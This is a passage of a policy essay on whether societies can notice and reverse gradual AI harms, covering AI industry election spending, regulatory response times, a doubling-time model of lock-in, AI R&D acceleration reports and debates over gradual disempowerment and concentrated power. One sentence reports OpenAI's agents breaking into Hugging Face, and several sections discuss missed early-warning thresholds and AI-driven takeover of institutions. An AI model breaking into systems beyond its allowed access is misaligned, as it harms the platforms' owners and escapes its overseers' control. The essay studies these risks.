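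After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and that the largest network was spending mostly on safe seats. Campaign-finance experts told him that the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. The networks' largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

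The wider results look worse for the industry than they are. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had supported the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. But crypto companies spent far more than AI companies did, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. It was also a good year for Democrats, who took control of Congress. That explains at least part of why most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including those supported by the network that wants more regulation.

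Political spending can still help an industry that loses elections. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that crypto groups spend small amounts on candidates who are certain to win, partly to reward loyalty, and that much of their leverage comes from legislators' fear of them. She thinks the defeats have reduced that fear. Companies can also influence laws after an election, when fewer people are watching. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their main products.

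Gilens and Page would expect business to do best when lawmakers work out the details of a bill. On a ballot measure, voters decide the question themselves, and lobbyists cannot amend the wording afterwards. A bill about chatbots passes through committees, where the definition of "companion" can decide which companies it covers, and few voters will read it.

### Which harms get a response?

Most of the quick responses involved an identifiable victim or building. To test whether that pattern holds, the table also includes cases in which people cannot easily tell that they are victims. It gives the time from an early public report to the first binding rule written specifically for the problem.

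| Harm | Who can point to it | Early public report | First binding response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual fake images of real people (US) | The person in the picture | October 2023 | Federal law, May 2025 | 19 months |
| Companion chatbots and children (US) | Bereaved families | October 2024 | New York law in force, November 2025 | About a year |
| Data centres (US) | Neighbours and electricity customers | When a project is announced | Local bans and moratoriums | Varies by town |
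| Biased hiring software | Few applicants, since most never learn why they failed | October 2018 | New York City audit rule, July 2023 | Nearly 5 years |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Few applicants, for the same reason | August 2025 | None that limits it, though some states will require reports | 15 months by December 2026 |

The image case began when boys in New Jersey and Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls at their schools. Some of the girls and their parents campaigned for a law, and Congress passed one that makes publishing such images a crime and requires websites to remove them. The hiring case began with a Reuters report that Amazon had dropped an experimental recruiting program because it marked down women. New York City eventually required employers to have such tools audited for bias, and the equivalent European duties are now due nine years after the report. Discrimination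 law already covered biased software, but rejected applicants could seldom use it without knowing that software had been involved.

Five cases are too few to prove anything, and other explanations, such as the victims' age, fit some of them. Many people accept that adults may choose a risky product, but few say that about a 14-year-old. Adults have also died after long conversations with chatbots, and their families have gone to court, yet most of the new rules concern minors. An identifiable victim therefore seems less likely to lead to new rules when the victim is an adult.

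Cost also affects whether people act on a harm. Limiting teenagers' chatbot sessions costs OpenAI little, which may be one reason it supported the law, whereas limiting the automation of office work would cost its customers a lot. However, towns have blocked data centre projects worth a billion dollars, which is evidence against this explanation.

Georgia's election suggests that even a widely spread harm can get a quick response when it shows up as a number people notice and they already have a way to punish the person responsible. This seems to explain the pattern better than locality does. Higher electricity prices fall on millions of households, many of them far from any data centre, but each household gets a monthly bill, and Georgians elect the commissioners who approve the rates. Towns had a similar advantage over data centres because they controlled land use long before anybody built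 one.

Legislators can also respond quickly to a harm that has hardly happened. By the end of 2024, about twenty American states had restricted deceptive AI-generated material in elections. The likely victims of this material were the legislators themselves, which fits the rest of the pattern but is not very reassuring about harms to other people.

A sudden incident gets attention even faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators reported within weeks, and California sued within about four months.

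Supporters of the correction argument can fairly object that the payroll study of beginners' jobs appeared only in August 2025 and that economists still dispute the cause of the decline. Requiring employers to report more is a sensible first step when the cause is uncertain, and chatbot laws also took about a year to follow the first lawsuit. If the evidence gets stronger and legislatures still do nothing by 2030, the comparison will be much more damaging to the supporters' argument.

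But harm to jobs lacks most of what helped in the faster cases. A graduate who gets no reply to her applications has no one to sue and no bill showing what she has lost. India long failed to end everyday hunger that everyone could see, which suggests that better statistics alone may not be enough. Firms that save on wages will argue against any restriction, and many of their customers will enjoy lower prices.

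The anger about data centres could still spread to jobs. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" in American politics. Campaigners who organised over electricity bills already have volunteers, supporter lists and politicians who owe them favours. They would need a different remedy for job losses, because towns cannot require law firms to hire trainees.

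## Is there enough time between noticing a harm and losing the chance to reverse it?

The time assumption is that a remedy takes effect before the harm becomes very hard to undo. A campaign over jobs might take years to produce a law, and firms would keep reorganising their work around AI in the meantime. Earlier slow harms took between two decades and a century to correct, but a refinery, for example, could have stopped adding lead to petrol at any point. Some AI harms may become hard to undo much sooner.

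### A simple calculation

The calculation below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a harm doubles in size every d years. People recognise it when it reaches level R, and it locks in when it reaches level L. The harm has to double log₂(L/R) times to get from R to L, so the time available, or window, is

window = d × log₂(L/R)

Correction succeeds only if people can attribute the harm to its cause, decide what to do and put the remedy into effect before the harm becomes irreversible.

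In a hypothetical country, hospitals let AI read medical scans. Researchers notice a problem when 5 percent of hospitals (R) no longer have a doctor who can read a scan unaided. At 80 percent (L), the skill becomes almost impossible to restore, because too few hospitals can still teach it. L is 16 times R, so the harm has to double four times to reach L. Researchers take three years to show that AI is responsible, politicians take three more to agree on a rule, and hospitals take two to comply, for a total delay of eight years.

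If the harm doubles every five years, the window is 20 years and the country has 12 to spare. If it doubles every year, the window is four years, and the country loses the skill while politicians are still discussing the rule. With these levels and this delay, correction works only if the doubling time, d, is more than two years.

The table shows what happens to the fast case when one thing changes.

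| Change to the case where d is one year | Window | Does an eight-year delay fit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | No |
| Researchers notice at 2.5 percent instead of 5 | 5 years | No |
| Growth slows as the harm nears 100 percent of hospitals | About 6 years | No |
| After one year, a temporary rule slows the doubling time to three years | 10 years | Yes |
| The harm levels off at 60 percent | No limit | Yes |

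Halving R lengthens the window by one doubling time, because the harm has to double once more before it locks in. That adds five years when the harm grows slowly but only one year when it grows fast, so better monitoring adds the least time where people need it most. To get an eight-year window in the fast case by monitoring alone, researchers would have to notice the problem when it affected one hospital in 320.

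A crude temporary rule can do more. If it lengthens the doubling time to three years after the first year, the remaining three doublings take nine years. Polanyi made the same point about the kings who slowed the English enclosures. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

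If a harm levels off below L, the level past which it can't be reversed, there is no deadline for reversing it. If four hospitals in ten insist that their doctors keep practising the skill, the country can take thirty years to act and still recover it, although the delay will harm patients at the other hospitals. Many harms level off, because they run out of people to affect or because people adapt. Harms also don't always grow by doubling. If the share of affected hospitals rose by five percentage points a year, it would take 15 years to get from 5 percent to 80.

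In this formula, d matters most. Using half the true value of L makes the estimated window one doubling time too short, while using half the true value of d cuts the whole estimate in half. Much of the disagreement about gradual AI harms is therefore about d.

### How fast people take up AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect d to be long. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that diffusion takes decades, and the first reason they give is safety. They had helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check, as hospitals found with Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's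 predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

Organisations also have to change before a technology raises productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. High adoption figures for AI can hide a similar lag. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

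Developers need time to learn, too. A program can master chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to show that their cars were safe before putting more of them on harder roads. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every industry and sometimes in every firm. They can answer some questions only by experimenting on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

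Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if adoption were so fast that regulators could not intervene in time. When they wrote in 2025, they had not seen rapid adoption in any task where mistakes have serious consequences, and they named the adoption rate as a figure to watch. They also think slow regulation is a problem even if diffusion never speeds up.

The surveys of late 2026 mostly support them. Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how hard they had to think. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports another study in which 28 percent used it at least weekly.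 Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's December article about Goldman Sachs and layoffs show that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that use at work is rising gradually.

But a national average is weak evidence about any one profession. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, so the harm to young programmers could happen in full while the national figure stayed low.

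Spending on AI is growing much faster than the number of people who use it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, or doubling every four months. This is compatible with the surveys because a firm that already uses AI can keep giving it more work, which the Gallup question would not measure. The share of employees who use AI daily can double fewer than three times before it includes everybody.

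Neither figure measures harm, since much of the new spending may be entirely beneficial, but they suggest different values of d for different harms. Loneliness from companion chatbots probably depends on how many people use them and for how long, so user surveys are the better guide. The loss of a professional skill depends on how much of the job people hand over to AI, so revenue figures may be the better guide there.

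### How fast AI improves

A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess whether AI is speeding up its own development. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

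The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers.

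Google reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI has automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google credited its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

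The two companies may be at different stages, and the assessments also measured different things. METR looked mainly at how quickly scores rise on tasks with clear answers, while Google asked whether the whole research process had sped up. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

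Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports the claim that progress has sped up but points to another cause. Three of its four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Acceleration from a one-off improvement like this might fade, while AI doing research could keep speeding up progress, since better models would produce still better models.

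Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that possibility would imply. Cotra is employed by METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. For better methods alone to double the overall pace, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers find better methods through their own work and experiments that use computing power. In a simple model where these two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the speed-up today is about tenfold. If it keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

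Cotra estimates that making researchers ten times faster only doubles the rate at which the models improve, because experiments still take computing power. This also gives some support to people who expect slow effects. A hospital that buys the improved model is further limited by safety tests, staff training and its budget, so the effect on patients may speed up by much less than a factor of two.

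Faster progress also makes it harder to notice problems early. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Even a company with complete access to its own data can notice late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic missed the crossing in its August report. A delay of a few months matters much more if d is four months than if it is five years.

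### Which harms depend on which speed

Most of the harms that worry people about everyday AI depend on use, so doubling the speed of research at Anthropic does not halve d for them. But better AI raises the level at which the harm stops growing. Suppose today's AI can do 30 percent of what trainee accountants do. Once every firm uses it for that work, the loss of training posts levels off, perhaps at a point from which the profession can recover. If a later model can do 80 percent of the work, the profession may lose nearly all its training posts. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that diffusion is slow while METR is right that capability is rising fast. Accountants might then have a long time to reverse the loss before the chance is gone.

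The electricity comparison may also fit the first adoption of AI better than later improvements. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric power. A firm that has connected AI to its records and reorganised its work around it can often switch to a much better model by changing a setting, though it would still need to check the new model's work.

Some harms follow soon after AI capabilities improve. AI companies are the first users of their own models, so they don't have to wait for customers to reorganise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the figure suggests that a firm built around AI can change how it works within a year or two. If leading in AI research lets a company pull further ahead,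 economic and political power could become concentrated in a few companies while most other businesses are still trying out chatbots.

Expectations can change even faster. If employers stop hiring beginners because of what they expect AI to do next year, d depends on news about AI, regardless of what the firms have installed.

### When a change becomes hard to undo

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that examined the motor car in the early twentieth century. The commission could still shape the technology, but it considered dust from untarred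 roads the most serious problem and could not foresee the car's main harms.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. In terms of the calculation, he put more hope in raising L, by keeping choices reversible for longer, than in lowering R, by seeing harms sooner.

Reversing a harm gets harder each year until nobody is able or willing to do it, so lock-in rarely happens at an exact point. How quickly reversal becomes impractical depends on what has changed, and the times in the table are rough estimates.

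| What has changed | What people must do to reverse it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with an AI supplier | Wait for renewal, move the data, retrain staff | One to five years |
| Data centres and the power plants built for them | Close or convert them and accept the loss, or let them wear out | Up to several decades |
| A skill that workers have stopped using | Practise it again | Months |
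| A skill that nobody teaches any more | Find or train teachers, then train a new generation | Ten to twenty years |
| Political power | Defeat or persuade the people who hold it | No natural end date |

Contracts are the easiest commitments to undo, although a firm that has dismissed the people who did the work cannot simply go back when the contract ends. Even an expensive investment like a data centre is not entirely permanent, because its chips go out of date within several years and the owners must repeatedly decide whether to keep spending. The buildings and power plants last much longer, and a town that relies on their taxes has a reason to keep them open.

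A doctor who has let AI find adenomas for a year can probably recover her own skill quickly with practice, but a skill is harder to recover once a whole profession has lost it. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s, the agency in charge found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency relearned how to make the material by about 2008, after a year's delay to the programme and about $69 million in extra costs. The circumstances were favourable, because the government was a wealthy customer that knew exactly what it had lost and badly wanted it back. A country whose accountants had gradually lost the judgement to question an AI's figures might not know what was missing.

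Power is the hardest to take back because the people who have gained it can block the reversal. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a constitution whose poll tax and literacy test removed nearly all Black voters from the rolls, so they could no longer vote to repeal it. The effective remedy, the federal Voting Rights Act, came 75 years later and depended heavily on people outside the state. Registration among Black adults in Mississippi then rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent in roughly two years. A harm that can be repaired quickly can therefore still last for generations if it takes away the means of repairing it. L is very low for harms of this kind, since a small group may need only a modest advantage to change the rules in its favour.

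These differences matter more for the correction argument than the average d across all AI harms. Much of what happens in offices and schools over the next few years will be fairly easy to reverse, so it is plausible that there will be enough time to correct harms there. That assumption is weakest for changes that are both fast and hard to reverse, which could include a concentration of power among AI developers.

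### How far informed people disagree

The forecasts that would help settle d differ by more than a decade. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

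Two weeks later Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress. He saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Forecasters who watch Anthropic closely tend to expect less time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks the METR assessment should have surprised few people, but notes that it surprised METR's own staff. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement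 is not inevitable but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company profits when people think its technology is powerful, but METR's separate evidence makes its warning easier to believe.

These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A society could still be able to change course long after AI had matched every expert, if hospitals, firms and governments adopted it slowly and kept people able to work without it. It could also lose that ability earlier, through thousands of decisions to use ordinary AI. Still, the forecasts give some idea of how much warning governments might get. An eight-year correction that began today would finish at the end of 2034, well before Erdil's median date but about four years after Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

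The disagreement also makes it risky to plan for the average case. Suppose an official thinks there is one chance in five that a harm doubles every year and four chances in five that it doubles every five years, with L again at 16 times R. The average window is nearly 17 years, about twice the eight-year delay, but there is one chance in five that the window is only four years and the remedy arrives after the harm has locked in. If she could cut the delay to three years, the remedy would arrive in time in both cases.

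## Could AI weaken the institutions that are supposed to correct it?

The eight-year delay in the hospital example depends on the independence assumption, which is that AI will not weaken the institutions that correct harms. Under this assumption, researchers can still publish what they find, legislators still want votes, and officials can still make a hospital comply. Kulveit and colleagues reject the assumption because they expect AI to weaken these institutions even if nobody intends this and every AI system does roughly what its developer wants.

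### Votes, wages and soldiers

People keep large institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also do this without trying, because firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and armies need soldiers. They think this need matters more than the deliberate acts and is hard to appreciate because "we have never seen its absence".

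Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, so firms mostly make what people want. People can spend because they earn, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay workers. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes mainly to them, and firms have less reason to make things for them.

Governments have needed people too. Kulveit and colleagues argue, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, that rulers funded schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with autonomous weapons and automated surveillance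 would depend much less on soldiers and police.

Many deliberate acts also put pressure on employers because employers need workers. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers. A company that does obvious harm may struggle to recruit people, but it could use AI instead.

The closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its money from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar effects if governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits.

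*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have long given citizens subsidies and public-sector jobs. Those two countries are better examples of places where people can live comfortably with little say over who rules them.

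Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and many countries now adopting AI are also stable democracies. But most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay tax, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen to a democracy that needs hardly any workers.

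Pensioners have political influence even though governments rarely need their labour, and politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also doubts that people earn representation by paying tax. He points out that the "47%" of Americans who Mitt Romney said paid no federal income tax could still vote. He still agrees with most of the argument, because he thinks ordinary people's influence depends on what they could do if rulers ignored them, including refusing to work. Pensioners may be safe partly because the workers the state needs have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

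### Why people might notice and still fail to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice gradual AI harms and coordinate to stop them, mostly because coordination could fail. Suppose voters see firms replacing workers and ask for a law to protect jobs. Firms that profit from AI have a reason to lobby against the law and advertise the benefits of automation. If they win, they earn more and can spend more on the next campaign. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

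Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the usual hope that the economy, the state and culture will check one another, with governments regulating markets and public opinion restraining governments. One is that harm can spread through the same connections. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both legislators and public attitudes.

Government intervention can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on employers and more on the government, which now needs less from them. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content likewise gains power over what they read.

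Finally, the economy, the state and social life may all come to rely less on people during the same years, because AI offers firms lower costs, ministries faster administration and lonely people company. A healthy state might be able to repair a damaged economy, but that would be harder if the state were changing too.

In the comments on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation. The co-author worried most that culture would change and people would come to believe that handing power to AI quickly is good. Davidson reasonably replied that if the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another and start out in fairly good condition, they might just as easily keep one another healthy. But he accepted that ordinary economic competition could produce the cultural change even while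 people kept their wealth. Much of the argument therefore depends on how strong that competition is.

### What happens to those who hold back

Suppose one bank has an employee approve every loan, while another lets AI decide in seconds and charges less. Customers move to the cheaper bank, and the careful bank either drops its rule or shrinks until the rule protects hardly anybody. This can happen even if no one at either bank wants to remove people from the decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure among countries, since a government that insists on human control of its army or its economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. They also expect people to stop training for work that AI seems likely to take, which makes AI more likely to replace them.

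Mowshowitz thinks the argument must also assume that owners will set up AI systems to act on their own, because consulting a person slows the systems down. He says the economist Tyler Cowen missed this by assuming that people would own the AI systems and therefore control them. Davidson answers that an owner can let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds. If Davidson is right, competition could take most decisions away from people without taking their property.

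Within a country, a law can protect a careful bank by binding its rivals too, which is what Josiah Wedgwood wanted for his potteries. Between countries, much depends on how much growth a country gives up by being cautious. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the cautious one grows 2 percent a year while the other grows 3. After twenty years the cautious economy is about 18 percent smaller, a gap many countries live with. If the rates are 3 and 13 percent, it ends up less than a sixth of the other's size and might struggle to defend itself or keep its skilled workers.

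Nobody knows which case AI will resemble more. Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, because every limit means forgoing some benefit, which creates a reason to evade it. They think lasting protection would need international coordination.

### Kasirzadeh's account of eroding resilience

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions may keep running smoothly after they stop needing people, whereas Kasirzadeh describes institutions that break. She uses systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance spreads between connected parts. In her account, different AI systems disturb different parts of the economy, politics and the military. These disturbances amplify one another, and each leaves society less able to recover from the next.

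Surveillance is one of her examples. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds by watching them more closely still. People who think someone may be watching also censor themselves, so journalists and opposition parties hear less from them.

In her scenario for 2040, automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and because companies resist the taxes to pay for it. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, so citizens can hardly organise to demand those taxes. The harms are worse together because each makes another harder to remedy.

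Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and for corrective feedback that contains the damage up to some threshold. She leaves finding the threshold and the warning signs to future research. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she does not estimate how likely it is.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to the way Covid-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But connections between countries also spread the remedy. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and several countries were giving people vaccines before the end of that year.

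### Jedlička's case for resistance

Jedlička argues that both accounts treat people as onlookers. He observes that people act on what they believe a technology means. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom may restrict it before it can do either. He calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity", in which the mere expectation of superhuman AI causes an upheaval that could redirect or stop the technology.

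His historical examples are the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. His recent ones include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. He adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could.

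Other people will defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it or because they have grown attached to it. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" as rival political blocs. The user campaign to bring back GPT-4o was a small, early sign of such loyalty.

He also doubts that every country would drift the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and may absorb job losses better, while China's Communist Party can directly control how firms use AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "global and permanent", which would require these very different systems to fail in the same direction. They would presumably reply that countries that resist the drift would fall behind their competitors, which is a strong argument if AI opens a ten-point gap in growth but a weak one if the gap is one point.

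### Does resistance correct the harm?

The American votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička. Those towns didn't have workers whom Meta badly needed, but their votes and control over land were enough, so people can sometimes block a powerful company without any bargaining power as workers. The towns still relied on officials, judges and police officers to enforce the result, and these are jobs that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over.

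Jedlička's older examples are less encouraging. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and mill owners went on mechanising. After the Swing Riots, the authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The riots may still have changed politics. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act followed in 1832, but it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men and left out the labourers who had rioted.

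The writers' strike is his best example of correction. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and not to treat its output as a writer's work. The strike succeeded because the studios needed scripts and couldn't get enough of them elsewhere. Its success therefore also supports the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect that kind of leverage to shrink.

Unions are already under pressure from other technology. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026) reviews research on this, including work on how digital platforms blur the line between employees and contractors, causing workers to lose the protection of American labour law.

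Anger can also help politicians who have no plan to fix the problem. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research linking exposure to automation with votes for right-wing populist parties, which often do not support wider welfare payments. Government compensation for displaced workers did not prevent the shift.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical model of when unrest produces lasting gains. In the model, the elite gives the majority just enough to make revolt not worth the risk, so the threat of revolt wins concessions without a revolt taking place. But the threat comes and goes, and the majority can't trust the elite to keep its promises once the threat fades. Concessions last only when people turn them into institutions, such as the right to vote or constitutional social rights.

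If the model is right, surveillance that made revolt hopeless would also shrink the concessions. Workers would gain the most from a conflict over AI if it happened while employers and governments still needed them, and if they used it to win rights instead of one-off payments.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from the societies that survived. His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but the conflict he expects could leave people either more or less able to correct AI's harms.

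### Would people still own everything?

Davidson objects to the argument for a different reason. Even if nobody earned a wage, he says, people would still own the companies, land and machines, so the income would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, owners could cheaply run more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of computing power. Governments could also tax any surplus at more than 50 percent.

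People with money would still decide which films, news and companions were worth making. Davidson accepts that AI content could exploit some of them, but he expects those people to do visibly badly and the rest to copy those who are doing well.

He also can't see how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems served them faithfully. Those leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where events were heading, and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which well-behaved AI leaves every human powerless is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

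Two *Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors answered him in the comments. They argued that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. They also argued that culture shapes what buyers want, so whoever produces most of the culture influences demand, and that formal power can outlast real power. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he has almost no say over it.

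Another commenter objected to the example of British kings because Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II. The objection is fair, and it leaves the co-authors without a clear historical case of rulers losing control slowly and without a fight.

To address dependence on the state, Davidson proposes giving everyone money from AI taxes and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not need a new political decision every year. A government could still confiscate the investments, but that would probably be harder than cutting a benefit.

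His argument gives much less reason to hope that democracies will correct AI's harms. He says that only a small fraction of people would hold most of the capital. Firms would compete to please that group, which could also pay for election campaigns and newspapers. Its members would have good reason to stop a harm that threatened them, but little reason to restore other people's influence. When Mississippi took the vote from its Black citizens, the effective remedy came from outside the state. If power became concentrated in the same way everywhere, there would be no outsiders to help.

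Concentrated power need not last. Americans weakened the industrialists of the late nineteenth century, but those industrialists needed workers, who could strike. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a measure of humanity's influence can omit how that influence is divided among people. If a few hundred people made every important decision, humanity might still score well on such a measure, although nearly everyone else would have lost as much influence as if AI had taken over.

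### How much work would AI have to take?

Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as an open research question. The answer probably differs for each source of influence.

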